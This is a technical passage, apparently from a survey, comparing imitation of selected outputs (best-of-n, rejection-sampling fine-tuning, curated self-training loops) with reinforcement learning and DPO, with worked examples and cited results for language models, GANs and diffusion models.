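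The full guarantees assume a softmax linear model, in which the score of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the model can represent every round's target. Training a real network also changes its features, and the network may not be able to represent the target.

The simplified methods also treat a response as a single unit, whereas GRPO as commonly used corrects each token using only that token's probability ratio, ignoring those of earlier tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this makes the correction biased. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step the simplified version omits. The guarantees therefore support the use of resets but do not cover any existing implementation of PPO or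 GRPO.

### What imitation of best-of-n inherits

The best-of-n guarantee applies to outputs drawn from the base model, and extending it to a model trained to imitate the selected outputs requires a bound on the imitation error. Suppose best-of-n produces an optimal output with probability at least 1 − ε, and the imitator's probability for any set of outputs differs from that of best-of-n by at most δ. Then the imitator produces an optimal output in a single draw with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. The imitator avoids repeated sampling, but the bound on the probability of missing an optimal output rises from ε to ε + δ.

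Huang and colleagues do not analyse fine-tuning on filtered outputs themselves. They state that similar guarantees on the number of samples exist and cite two other papers. The more relevant one is by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. They analyse a developer who draws up to m answers per prompt, keeps the first correct one and drops the prompt if there is none. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the accuracy of the fine-tuned model is at least

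1 − (Z/a) × √(2 log(M/δ′) / N)

where N is the number of kept examples and M is the number of different models that training could return. Z is the average chance that a prompt yields an example, and a is the same chance for the hardest prompt. The ratio Z/a measures how badly the kept data under-represent hard prompts.

Suppose the base model solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With M = 1,000,000, N = 10,000 and δ′ = 0.05, one draw per prompt gives a guaranteed accuracy of 71%. Ten draws per prompt reduce Z/a from 5 to 1.27 and raise the guarantee to 93% for the same number of examples. More draws help even if the dataset stays the same size, because they make its mix of prompts more balanced.

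These numbers depend heavily on M. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that, if each counted as a separate model, the bound would be informative only with more than 100 billion examples. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of models is much smaller, especially for strong base models, but they do not calculate it for a real model. Their theorem also assumes that the model can represent the filtered distribution and that training finds the best fit.

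The assumption about training is easier to justify for imitation than for a policy gradient. In a softmax linear model, the SFT loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but the average reward offers no such guarantee. In the three-way example, best-of-30 produces the excellent output with probability 0.96. The SFT gradient for that output's score is 0.96 minus the model's current probability of producing it, so the gradient is largest when the model almost never produces that output. The policy gradient is then close to zero. But this advantage depends on keeping the best of many draws. A filter that accepted both excellent and good outputs would leave the good one four times as common as the excellent one.

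Direct optimisation can have the advantage when the base model's coverage is poor. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, compare SFT on best-of-n outputs with KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They prove that both succeed when coverage is good, and that SFT is then optimal in a worst-case sense. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can succeed even without good coverage. Their reward is the base model's own log-probability for a response, not an external judgement, so the results do not transfer directly to preference training. They also assume that training minimises each loss, which rules out the kind of stalling that causes coverage collapse.

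### Whether real training collapses in this way

The lower bound disproves the fifth premise as a general claim, but Huang and colleagues did not train a language model. Their example shows only that collapse is possible, and it requires graded rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct response is optimal, so the response coverage for a single prompt is one divided by the accuracy. If each prompt had its own parameters and there were no KL penalty, small exact gradient steps would raise the accuracy and therefore improve coverage.

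The mechanism therefore cannot fully explain why GRPO solved fewer Lean problems at 256 attempts. In that case, updates for some problems may have damaged the model's answers to others, or the small samples may have produced misleading updates. The mechanism also does not explain why PPO often made Pythia worse by its own judge, since the average reward in the theorem's example rises during the collapse.

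Some developers already reset the reference, as with DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models. ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, uses resets because the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference had come to dominate the loss and slow training. ProRL supports the claim that resets allow further progress, but it is not evidence that coverage had collapsed.

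## Repeating the cycle of selection and imitation

A single round of selection can change a model only by a limited amount. For example, a model trained with SFT on the winners of pairs cannot win more than two thirds of its comparisons with the base model. The obvious remedy is to sample from the new model and select again. The fourth premise of the argument for equivalence is that these further rounds produce the rest of the shift.

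### Repeated best-of-n

The premise is true of best-of-n if each round of imitation is exact. In the toy example, one round of best-of-2 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.16, 0.33, 0.32 and 0.19. The fractions of outputs with a reward no higher than each one's are then 0.16, 0.49, 0.81 and 1. A second round squares these fractions, and the differences between successive squares give probabilities of 0.026, 0.215, 0.416 and 0.344. Best-of-4 from the base model gives the same probabilities because it raises the original fractions to the fourth power. Sessa and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they imitate best-of-2 repeatedly. Each round doubles the effective number of draws, so the limit on the win rate against the base model rises from 2/3 after one round to 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three.

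Repeating the cycle also reduces the number of draws needed. Best-of-64 takes 64 draws for each kept output, whereas six rounds of best-of-2 take two per kept output in each round, or 12 in total. However, the model must be trained six times, and each round can introduce errors that carry over to the next.

Later rounds shrink some of these errors and enlarge others. Suppose that after the first round the trained model gives A a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.16, and D 0.15 instead of 0.19. An exact second round then produces probabilities of 0.040, 0.241, 0.442 and 0.278 for A, B, C and D. A's excess falls from 0.04 to 0.014 because selection removes bad outputs, but D's shortfall grows from 0.04 to 0.066. If the model had stopped producing D after the first round of training, later rounds would have no examples of it to select.

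Rare outputs are the most likely to be missed. If the best output has a probability of one in a million, exact imitation of best-of-2 would almost double that probability in each of the early rounds. But a developer who makes 20,000 draws in the first round has only a 2% chance of seeing that output. Repeating the cycle therefore efficiently favours good outputs that the model already produces fairly often, but does little to find new ones.

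### When users choose among several outputs

Repeated selection has an even closer connection to reinforcement learning when the selection is noisy. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a user picks one of K outputs from the current model, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. Midjourney users make this kind of choice among four images, and some public datasets contain only the images that users picked.

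The analysis assumes the Luce rule, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The user picks output y with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. If p is the current model, the chosen outputs have the distribution

p(y) × average of [ K × exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + S) ]

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates and the average is over random draws of them. When K is large, S/K is close to the model's average value of exp(r), which is the same for every y. The fraction then approaches exp(r(y)) divided by that average, so one round of selection and exact imitation produces the tilted distribution with β = 1.

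The next round starts from this distribution and multiplies it by exp(r) again. After t rounds, the base distribution has been multiplied by exp(t × r), which is the tilted distribution with

β = 1/t

Imitating users' choices t times therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 1/t, although the developer never sees a reward or a rejected output. (Resetting the reference in reinforcement learning, as in the previous section, produces the same sequence.)

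| Selection in the toy example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 2 candidates | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| One round, 4 candidates | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| One round, unlimited candidates | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| Two rounds, unlimited candidates | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 |

The equality holds only with unlimited candidates, and four is far from that limit. With K candidates, no output can become more than K times as likely in one round, so a small K slows the shift.

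Reinforcement learning with a fixed β has a target at which it can stop. The loop has no stopping point before it reaches the best outputs, because β falls with every round. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop, and the number of rounds takes the place of the penalty.

### Where the loop ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) never falls, for any K of at least 2. The reason is visible in a single batch. Write e₁ to e_K for the candidates' values of exp(reward). A random candidate has an expected value equal to their mean, and the user's choice exceeds it by

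Σ (eᵢ − eⱼ)² / (K × Σ eᵢ)

where the first sum is over all pairs of candidates. The gain is zero only if every candidate has the same reward. Averaged over batches, it is at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward the first model can produce. In the toy example with four candidates, this guarantees that the average of exp(reward) rises from 4.70 to at least 5.89 in the first round. It actually reaches 8.35.

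Progress is therefore fastest while the model's outputs vary in quality. Because exp(reward) has a maximum, the gains must eventually shrink to zero, and so must the variance. If the first model gives the best outputs a positive probability, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs. In the toy example, only D remains. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions.

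With right-or-wrong rewards, this limit is the filtered distribution, which a verifier filter reaches in one round. A second round would change nothing, because every output would already be correct. So when repeated RFT does improve a model, as in Chaudhry's experiment, the gain must come from something the ideal theory leaves out, such as incomplete training in the first round or later rounds finding correct answers to prompts that had yielded none. The fourth premise is needed most for graded rewards, where a single round does not reach the target.

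### Mixing in the original data

To stop the loop from running to its limit, a developer can add original data in every round. Let c be the fraction of each training set that consists of users' choices, with the rest drawn from the original distribution. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) then stays above its original value by at least a fixed amount, which is proportional to the original variance. If c is below 1/K, they also prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

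log[ (1 − c) / (1 − cK) ]

With four candidates, the limit is 0.41 when 10% of the data comes from users' choices and 1.39 when 20% does. At 25%, the guarantee no longer holds.

A simpler protection applies at any K. Since a fraction 1 − c of every training set comes from the original distribution, no output can fall below that fraction of its original probability. This preserves variety, but also bad outputs. With c = 0.5 and unlimited candidates, the toy loop settles at probabilities of 0.21, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.47. It produces A more often than C, although C has a much higher reward.

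Ferbach and colleagues compare the added data to the KL penalty in RLHF, since both raise reward while limiting the distance from the starting model. The resemblance is only partial. Solving for the point at which the mixed loop stops changing gives a distribution proportional to

p(y) / (Λ − exp(r(y)))

where p is the original distribution and Λ is a constant. This is the optimum given earlier for the reversed penalty, KL(p‖q), with exp(reward) in place of the reward. In the toy example, the loop's average reward is 1.88, and a tilted distribution equally far from the base model achieves 2.00.

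### How repetition amplifies a small bias

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each round, they generated 50,000 images, used simulated choices to keep 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. The rewards came from an image classifier that was 92% accurate.

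In the first experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes, as the theory predicts.

In the second experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whichever class that was, so it did not explicitly favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal, with similar results in three separate runs. If every image in one class had an exp(reward) 5% higher than every image in another, the ratio of the first class to the second would grow by 63% in ten rounds and more than elevenfold in 50.

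Precision, a measure of how many generated images look realistic, rose, but the overall distance from the real photographs increased sharply. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of that increase to the unequal class proportions. When one third of the training data was selected images and the rest was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

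Reinforcement learning with the same reward and a weak KL penalty has the same target as imitation, so it would be biased towards the same classes if it reached that target.

Users' preferences may also change as they see more of a model's outputs, in which case no single β describes the loop. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that when preferences change this way, training only on users' choices drives the model towards a single output, and an early advantage can decide which one. With enough reference data in each round, the system has one stable outcome, whatever its starting point.

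### Selecting with several reward functions

The collapse onto the best outputs assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop in which each choice uses reward r₁ with probability w and reward r₂ otherwise. With many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by

w × exp(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − w) × exp(r₂(y))/Z₂

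where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). They prove that the model can keep two groups of outputs indefinitely, one for each reward, without any original data. Besides exact imitation and bounded rewards, the proof requires the following.

- **Separate groups.** An output belongs to a group if its reward is within ε of the highest possible value for that reward function. The groups must not overlap, and the first model must produce outputs from both.
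- **Strong disagreement.** Each group must score well below the maximum on the other group's reward. If the shortfall is Δ − ε, the leakage is κ = exp(−(Δ − 2ε)), which limits how much one reward can help the wrong group.
- **No successful compromise.** The multiplier for every output outside the two groups must stay below some fixed number less than 1.

Let κ₁ be the leakage under r₁ and κ₂ the leakage under r₂. If w is between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, the first group's long-run share is between (w − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and w/(1 − κ₂). For w = 0.5 and ε close to zero, the share must be between 0.47 and 0.53 if the gap is three points in both rewards, but only between 0.21 and 0.79 if the gap is one point in both.

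A less common preference can still disappear. Suppose there are only two outputs, X and Y, and r₁ scores X one point higher while r₂ scores Y one point higher. When Y's probability is close to zero, a choice based on r₁ multiplies it by 0.37 and a choice based on r₂ multiplies it by 2.72. If 20% of the choices are based on r₂, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.84, so Y disappears. At 30% the multiplier is 1.07, so Y recovers. The threshold for the share of choices based on r₂ is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two outputs' scores. This is 27% for a gap of one point and about 5% for a gap of three.

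The condition on compromises is also hard to meet. Suppose X scores 3 on r₁ and 0 on r₂, Y scores the reverse, X and Y start out equally common, and each reward governs half of the choices. A third output that scores 2 on both rewards will die out. If it scores 2.5 on both, its multiplier stays above 1 and it eventually replaces X and Y. That may be a good outcome, since both groups of users like the compromise, but the model no longer produces two kinds of output.

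When the groups are far apart, the first group's share approaches w. Falahati and colleagues show that this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard game-theory formula for a fair compromise. The split maximises the first group's gain to the power w, multiplied by the second group's gain to the power 1 − w. They compare the split only with other mixtures of the two groups, so they do not show that it is fairer than a compromise output.

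They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds, with each reward favouring a different class. Class entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the ten classes, with a maximum of 2.30. FID measures how far the images are from the real photographs, so lower is better.

| Rewards | Class entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 | 83.2 |
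| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, used equally | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three, used equally | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five, used equally | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Using several rewards clearly prevented the complete collapse that one reward caused, though some of this improvement was inevitable because each added reward protected another class. With a 30:70 split and negligible leakage, however, the smaller group should keep about 30% of the images, which would give an entropy of at least 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.04, so almost all the images belonged to one class. Real retraining evidently protected the minority preference less than the idealised theory predicts.

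Falahati and colleagues also retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 rounds, generating 500 responses in each. Selecting only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Using each reward half the time kept both scores competitive. The share of distinct word pairs in the model's text, a measure of variety, ended at about 0.60 with both rewards, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 with only one.

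### When imitation mixes up different tasks

So far, every round has at least preserved the average reward. That guarantee can fail when a model learns several tasks and reuses attempts at one task as examples for another. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) study a popular method of this kind, outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. An agent attempts various tasks, the developer relabels each attempt with the outcome it achieved, and the agent learns to imitate that attempt whenever someone requests that outcome. The method is appealing because a failed attempt at one task can serve as a successful example of another.

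A machine with two buttons illustrates the problem. The left button releases a red ball half the time and a blue ball otherwise. The right button releases a blue ball 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent already behaves perfectly, pressing left when the user wants red and right when the user wants blue, and the user makes each request 50 times.

1. The 50 attempts at red produce 25 red balls and 25 blue ones.
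2. The 50 attempts at blue produce 45 blue balls and five failures.
3. After relabelling, there are 70 examples of getting a blue ball, of which 25 used the left button.
4. An agent that imitates them presses left 36% of the time when the user wants blue.

Its success rate for blue falls from 90% to 76%. Repeating the cycle lowers the rate to 68%, 64% and 61% in the next three rounds, and it approaches 50%. This happens because the agent presses left more often each round and so generates more left-button examples. More data or a larger network would not help, since the agent already imitates its examples perfectly.

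Eysenbach and colleagues explain such failures by splitting each round into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all tasks, and the second gives more weight to actions that often lead to the requested outcome. The second step always improves on the average, but the average may be much worse than the agent's previous behaviour on a given task. In their example, with two equally common tasks, one round lowers the reward by about 13%. They also prove that in some cases the reward falls at every round.

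They correct this by training a second model to imitate the average behaviour, dividing the new action probabilities by that model's probabilities, and multiplying by the agent's previous probabilities for the task. For a request for blue, this gives the left button a weight of (0.36/0.5) × 0 = 0, so the agent keeps pressing right. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%, but the gain was 149% when they made the training actions unbalanced and 62% when they made the goals unbalanced. The failure is therefore real, but its severity depends heavily on how much the tasks conflict and how evenly the data cover them.

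Reward-weighted imitation of a single task avoids the problem because there is nothing to average. If the agent collects data only for that task, each round multiplies each action's probability by its reward and renormalises. The new average reward is the old average of r² divided by the old average of r, which cannot be lower than the old average reward. In the toy example, the first round gives the reward-weighted target described earlier, with an average reward of 2, and the second raises the average to 2.3. With exact updates, repeating this leads to the best behaviour for the task.

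Ordinary RFT also avoids the averaging step, even with thousands of prompts, because it keeps each answer with the prompt that produced it. The danger would return if a developer reused a wrong answer to one prompt as a good answer to another.

### Pipelines that alternate the two routes

Early language-model pipelines, such as ReST-EM (2023), repeated only selection and imitation. More recent pipelines, including DeepSeek-R1's, often add reinforcement learning between the rounds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes DeepSeek-R1's training as a loop in which each stage gathers material for the next.

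These pipelines select outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, which relaxes the main limit on what selection can supply. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 30 samples will rarely include a correct solution. If reinforcement learning first raises the success rate to one in ten, 30 samples have a 96% chance of including one, which the imitation stage can then use to spread the skill.

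*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, gives an unusually detailed account.

1. The developers fine-tuned a general model on about 871,000 examples, followed by a smaller set of specialised ones.
2. They used reinforcement learning to turn it into separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, tool use and human preference.
3. The experts answered the kinds of prompts that the first stage had used, and rejection sampling removed faults such as mixing languages or reasoning for too long.
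4. A single new model learned from the remaining answers by SFT. It started from a checkpoint that predated all of this training.
5. The developers then applied reinforcement learning to the new model.

The new model did not inherit the experts' parameters, so it could benefit from their reinforcement learning only by imitating their outputs. The developers describe this as more stable and efficient than integrating the experts through reinforcement learning directly. Imitation still left room for improvement, since scores rose during the final stage by 3.2% on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics and 10.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The report does not compare this pipeline with one that omits the imitation stage, so its results are evidence that the combination works, but not that it is the best one.

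The final stage also uses a technique from selection. It discards any response whose average token-probability ratio falls outside 0.996 to 1.001, and any remaining token whose own ratio falls outside 0.5 to 2. It treats everything else as a fresh sample, without using importance weights to correct for changes in the model. The filter selects responses by how closely they match the current model, while the reward still determines the direction of the update. In a comparison over about 5,000 steps, the gradients were much less noisy than with PPO.

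Other developers use the same combination on a smaller scale. To build a model that operates phones, computers and websites, *MintAct* (2026) first trained one specialist per domain by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned a single model on about 90,000 successful attempts selected by a judge model, with each domain making up a quarter of the training mixture. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) added successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to its SFT data.

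On-policy distillation is an alternative to imitating selected outputs for merging such experts. The new model generates its own outputs and learns from the experts' probabilities for them. It therefore doesn't train only on text from other sources, but the experts have to run during training. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes trying both this method and RFT to combine four experts for a recommendation model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using on-policy distillation to merge an expert in agentic tasks with an expert in alignment, each trained with a short stage of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

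## Image, gene and molecule generators whose output probabilities cannot be computed

A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. Policy gradients, KL penalties and DPO all use this number. Many generators of images, genes and molecules produce samples easily, but nobody can calculate the probability of a given sample, so direct optimisation needs a substitute for it. Imitating selected outputs requires only samples, a way to choose among them and the procedure that trained the base model, so it works for these generators almost unchanged.

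### Generators trained against a critic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output, such as an image. The critic scores outputs and learns to score real examples above generated ones, while the generator learns to produce outputs with high scores. In the Wasserstein GAN, a common version, the two networks compete over

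average of D(x) over training examples − average of D(x) over generated examples

where D(x) is the critic's score for x. The critic tries to increase this difference and the generator tries to reduce it. A limit on how sharply the score can change between similar outputs keeps the difference finite. At its maximum, it measures the distance between the two distributions.

These generators produce an output without computing its probability. In one generator of handwritten digits, 128 random numbers determine 784 pixels. The generator's images therefore form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and almost every other image, including most real digits, has a probability density of zero. As a result, the log-probability ratios in DPO would be undefined for most pairs.

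Imitating selected outputs remains simple for these generators. Feedback GAN, which Gupta and Zou introduced in 2019 to design DNA sequences, begins by training an ordinary GAN on all the data. In each later round it generates samples, keeps those that a selector rates as having the desired property, and replaces the oldest training examples with them. GAN training then continues on the updated data, which eventually consists entirely of selected samples. This loop of selection and imitation is much like the one Ferbach and colleagues analysed, but with GAN training in place of the SFT loss.

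### Putting comparisons into the critic

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Differential-Critic GAN*, train the critic on the preferences instead. Their method, DiCGAN, takes pairs in which a user prefers x₁ to x₂ and gives each pair a ranking loss of

h = max(0, m − (D(x₁) − D(x₂)))

where m is the lead that the preferred example should have, set to 1 in the experiments. If the critic scores the two examples 1.5 and 0.2, the loss is zero. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is 0.5. The critic then maximises, and the generator minimises,

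average of D over training examples − average of D over generated examples − λ × average of h

with λ also set to 1. The generator still only tries to raise the scores of its outputs. Because preferred examples now have higher scores, it moves towards them and away from the rejected ones, which Feedback GAN would simply discard.

The first two terms pull the generator towards the whole training set, including the undesired part. To analyse this pull, Yao and colleagues restate the problem with a constraint: minimise the total ranking loss while keeping

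|average of D over training examples − average of D over generated examples| ≤ ε

They call the two forms equivalent, but this is imprecise, because the critic tries to widen the difference in the first form and must keep it small in the second. The constraint does show the practical difficulty, which is that comparisons can only slightly shift outputs that must stay close to the training data. DiCGAN therefore shifts the training data as well.

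1. Train an ordinary GAN on all the data.
2. Generate a batch of samples and substitute them for the oldest training examples.
3. Obtain comparisons between examples in the updated data.
4. Train the critic and the generator on the combined objective for a fixed number of steps.
5. Return to step 2.

Because of the second step, DiCGAN still relies partly on imitation. Its generator learns from its own earlier outputs, as Feedback GAN's does, but nobody selects them. In a test on handwritten digits, the share of the desired digit stayed constant without the ranking loss, rose slightly with the ranking loss alone, and reached almost 100% when data was also replaced. The comparisons evidently determined the direction of the shift, while repeated imitation let many small shifts add up.

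Yao and colleagues also offer a proof that the generator converges to the distribution of desired data. It assumes that there are enough comparisons, and a suitable λ, for the critic to learn the user's true scores, and that the contest between the two networks converges. Suppose a small fraction α of the training data is undesired. The proof has one round of training remove it all, which raises the average score by

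δ = α × (average score of desired data − average score of undesired data)

If the desired data start further away, at a distance T₀, the proof assumes that every round covers the same distance δ, so T₀/δ rounds, rounded up, are enough. But the formula implies that δ shrinks as undesired examples become rarer. With average scores of 1.5 and 0.2, δ is 0.13 when 10% of the data is undesired and 0.013 when 1% is. The argument is a reason to expect progress in the right direction, but it does not prove convergence in a fixed number of rounds.

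### Digits, faces and genes

The digit experiment used 50,000 MNIST images, 9.9% of them zeros, and a preference for smaller digits, which made zero the best output. A classifier supplied the preferences. With plentiful labels, DiCGAN and Feedback GAN both ended up producing only zeros, and a GAN trained on the real zeros alone produced 97.3% zeros. When Yao and colleagues limited the classifier to 5,000 labels, DiCGAN still produced 99.7% zeros, but Feedback GAN produced 10.3%, barely more than the original data contained. The gap narrowed as the limit rose to 500,000.

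In the second experiment, the desired outputs were old faces, which made up 22.1% of 30,000 celebrity photographs. The classifier could label 30,000 generated images. As before, lower FID is better.

| Training | Old faces | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GAN trained only on real old faces | 76.0% | 115.4 |
| GAN with the age label as an input | 8.3% | 79.7 |
| Feedback GAN | 24.7% | 51.6 |
| Generator fine-tuned to satisfy the classifier | 99.7% | 107.1 |
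| DiCGAN | 33.4% | 49.7 |
| DiCGAN with a StyleGAN network | 57.0% | 36.5 |

Selecting only the real old faces left 6,632 images, too few to train this GAN well, and the results were badly blurred. Fine-tuning on the classifier's output also ruined the images, because nothing kept them realistic. DiCGAN preserved image quality better, but two thirds of its faces were still young. The version in the last row uses a more advanced network than the baselines, so its lead over Feedback GAN is not due to the training method alone.

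The third experiment started from 3,655 gene sequences and tested how well each method could generate genes for antimicrobial peptides, which are short proteins active against bacteria, viruses and fungi. A program estimated the probability that a gene codes for such a peptide, and each method could query it 6,000 times. After training, 98.8% of DiCGAN's genes scored above the program's threshold of 0.8, compared with 29.0% of Feedback GAN's. However, only 67.0% of DiCGAN's genes and 57.8% of Feedback GAN's had a valid structure, with a start signal, a whole number of three-letter codons and a stop signal. At least 31.8% of DiCGAN's outputs therefore scored above the threshold without being valid genes, so the 98.8% figure overstates its success.

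The scarce-label results are good evidence for learning a general score from a few judgements, but weaker evidence against selection. DiCGAN's critic can apply what it learned from labelled samples to unlabelled ones, whereas Feedback GAN can keep a sample only after the classifier has labelled it. A stronger selection method would train a reward model on the same 5,000 labels and use it to select from as many samples as needed, as language-model developers do. Classifiers and the gene program, not people, made all the comparisons, so the experiments did not test the noisy, inconsistent judgements for which Yao and colleagues recommend pairwise preferences.

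### Why diffusion models lack a usable KL penalty

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, often about 50. At each step, a neural network predicts the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and the model draws a slightly cleaner image from that distribution. The probability of a single step is easy to compute, but the probability of the finished image cannot be computed because that would require adding up the countless paths that lead to it. The KL divergence between two models' final images cannot be computed for the same reason.

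Some developers leave the penalty out. Others penalise the divergence between the two models' whole paths, which they can compute step by step. This path penalty is at least as large as the intended one, because it also penalises new routes to the same image. It can also change the target. Suppose half of the possible starting noise always leads to output A, with a reward of 0, and the other half to D, with a reward of 3. With β = 1, the tilted distribution produces D with probability 0.95. A model trained with the path penalty must still produce D with probability 0.5, because the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same distribution, and a path to D from noise that originally led to A would incur an infinite penalty.

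Selection avoids the calculation. As an earlier section explained, the distribution of kept outputs is already optimal for a KL-penalised objective with a reshaped reward, and the penalty applies only to final outputs, not to the paths that produce them. Anil and colleagues use this fact in GRAFT, their procedure for fine-tuning diffusion models. GRAFT generates images, selects those with the highest reward, and trains the model on them in the usual way, by having it predict the noise added to each image. If training reproduces the kept distribution, the selection rule alone limits the divergence. Keeping the top 10 of 100 images cannot make any image more than ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most log 10, or about 2.3, even though nobody can compute its actual value.

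### Training only the noisy steps

GRAFT trains every denoising step. A variant called P-GRAFT trains only the early ones.

1. Generate images with the original model and save a partly denoised version of each.
2. Select images by the rewards of the finished versions.
3. Train the model on the saved versions of the selected images, using only the steps that lead from pure noise to that point.
4. To generate a new image, run the fine-tuned model up to that point and let the original model finish.

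The drawback of stopping early is that a half-finished image does not fully determine the reward of the finished one. Anil and colleagues measured how much the reward still varied when generation continued from a given point. For images, the variance was 0.0193 from pure noise, 0.0080 after a quarter of the steps, 0.0039 after half and 0.0019 after three quarters. The first quarter of the steps therefore removed more than half of the variance.

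The benefit is that the early steps are easier to learn. A very noisy image follows nearly the same bell-shaped distribution whatever the picture underneath, so the network needs only a small correction to a simple function. Anil and colleagues prove that the total correction beyond noise level t is at most e^(−2t)/(1 − e^(−2t)) times the total before it, or 16% at t = 1. A smaller correction is not necessarily easier to learn, but a further experiment supports the idea. The original model scored 66.3 on a measure of how well images match their prompts, and full fine-tuning raised this to 71.2. Using the fine-tuned model only for the first half of the steps gave 71.0, while using it only for the second half gave 68.1.

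In their main experiment, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2, an open image generator, on two sets of prompts. They kept the top 10 of 100 images per prompt for the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, and the best of four for the 5,600 training prompts of T2I-CompBench++. The baseline was DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that led to highly rewarded images. The reward was VQAScore, which rates the match between image and prompt from 0 to 100. The first two columns show results on the benchmark each model was trained on, and the last shows results for the GenAI-Bench model on a third set of prompts.

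| Training | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| DDPO | 65.7 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| GRAFT | 70.5 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| P-GRAFT, first quarter of steps | 69.5 | 74.3 | 79.4 |
| P-GRAFT, first half | 71.0 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| P-GRAFT, first three quarters | 71.9 | 76.2 | 81.0 |

The best version of P-GRAFT improved on the original model by 7.58% on GenAI-Bench and 10.04% on T2I-CompBench++. Anil and colleagues report the average of these gains, 8.81%, as the relative improvement. Most of it comes from plain selection and imitation. Restricting training to the noisier steps added 1.4 points on GenAI-Bench and 0.3 on T2I-CompBench++.

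DDPO never clearly beat the untrained model, and lack of computation was not the reason. It used 16,000 samples and 100,000 gradient calculations. A smaller GRAFT run on GenAI-Bench, which kept the best of four images, raised the score by about three points with only 6,400 samples and 2,000 gradient calculations. With different settings, DDPO's reward rose briefly and then collapsed after about 150 steps. A penalty on each denoising step prevented the collapse but brought little improvement. These results are stronger evidence about DDPO on a large, varied set of prompts than about direct optimisation in general.

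### Stable molecules without duplicates

In the molecule experiment, a verifier gave each molecule from a generator trained on the QM9 dataset a reward of 1 if it was stable and 0 otherwise. Anil and colleagues kept one copy of each distinct stable molecule, so that a few common structures would not dominate the training data.

The original model's molecules were stable 90.5% of the time. GRAFT raised this only to 90.8%, although it had nine times as many sampling rounds as P-GRAFT. Every molecule in the training set was stable, so exact imitation would have reached 100%. The second premise of the argument for equivalence, that imitation reproduces the selected distribution, therefore failed here.

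P-GRAFT raised the share of stable molecules from 90.5% to 92.6% when it trained the first three quarters of the steps, which cut the share of unstable molecules by about a fifth. Training only the first half left stability at 90.5%. The results differed because the reward varied only 2% less halfway through the process than it did from pure noise, but 37% less after three quarters. A molecule's stability is determined late in the process and an image's match to its prompt early, so the best place to stop training depends on the reward.

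### Evidence in favour of direct methods

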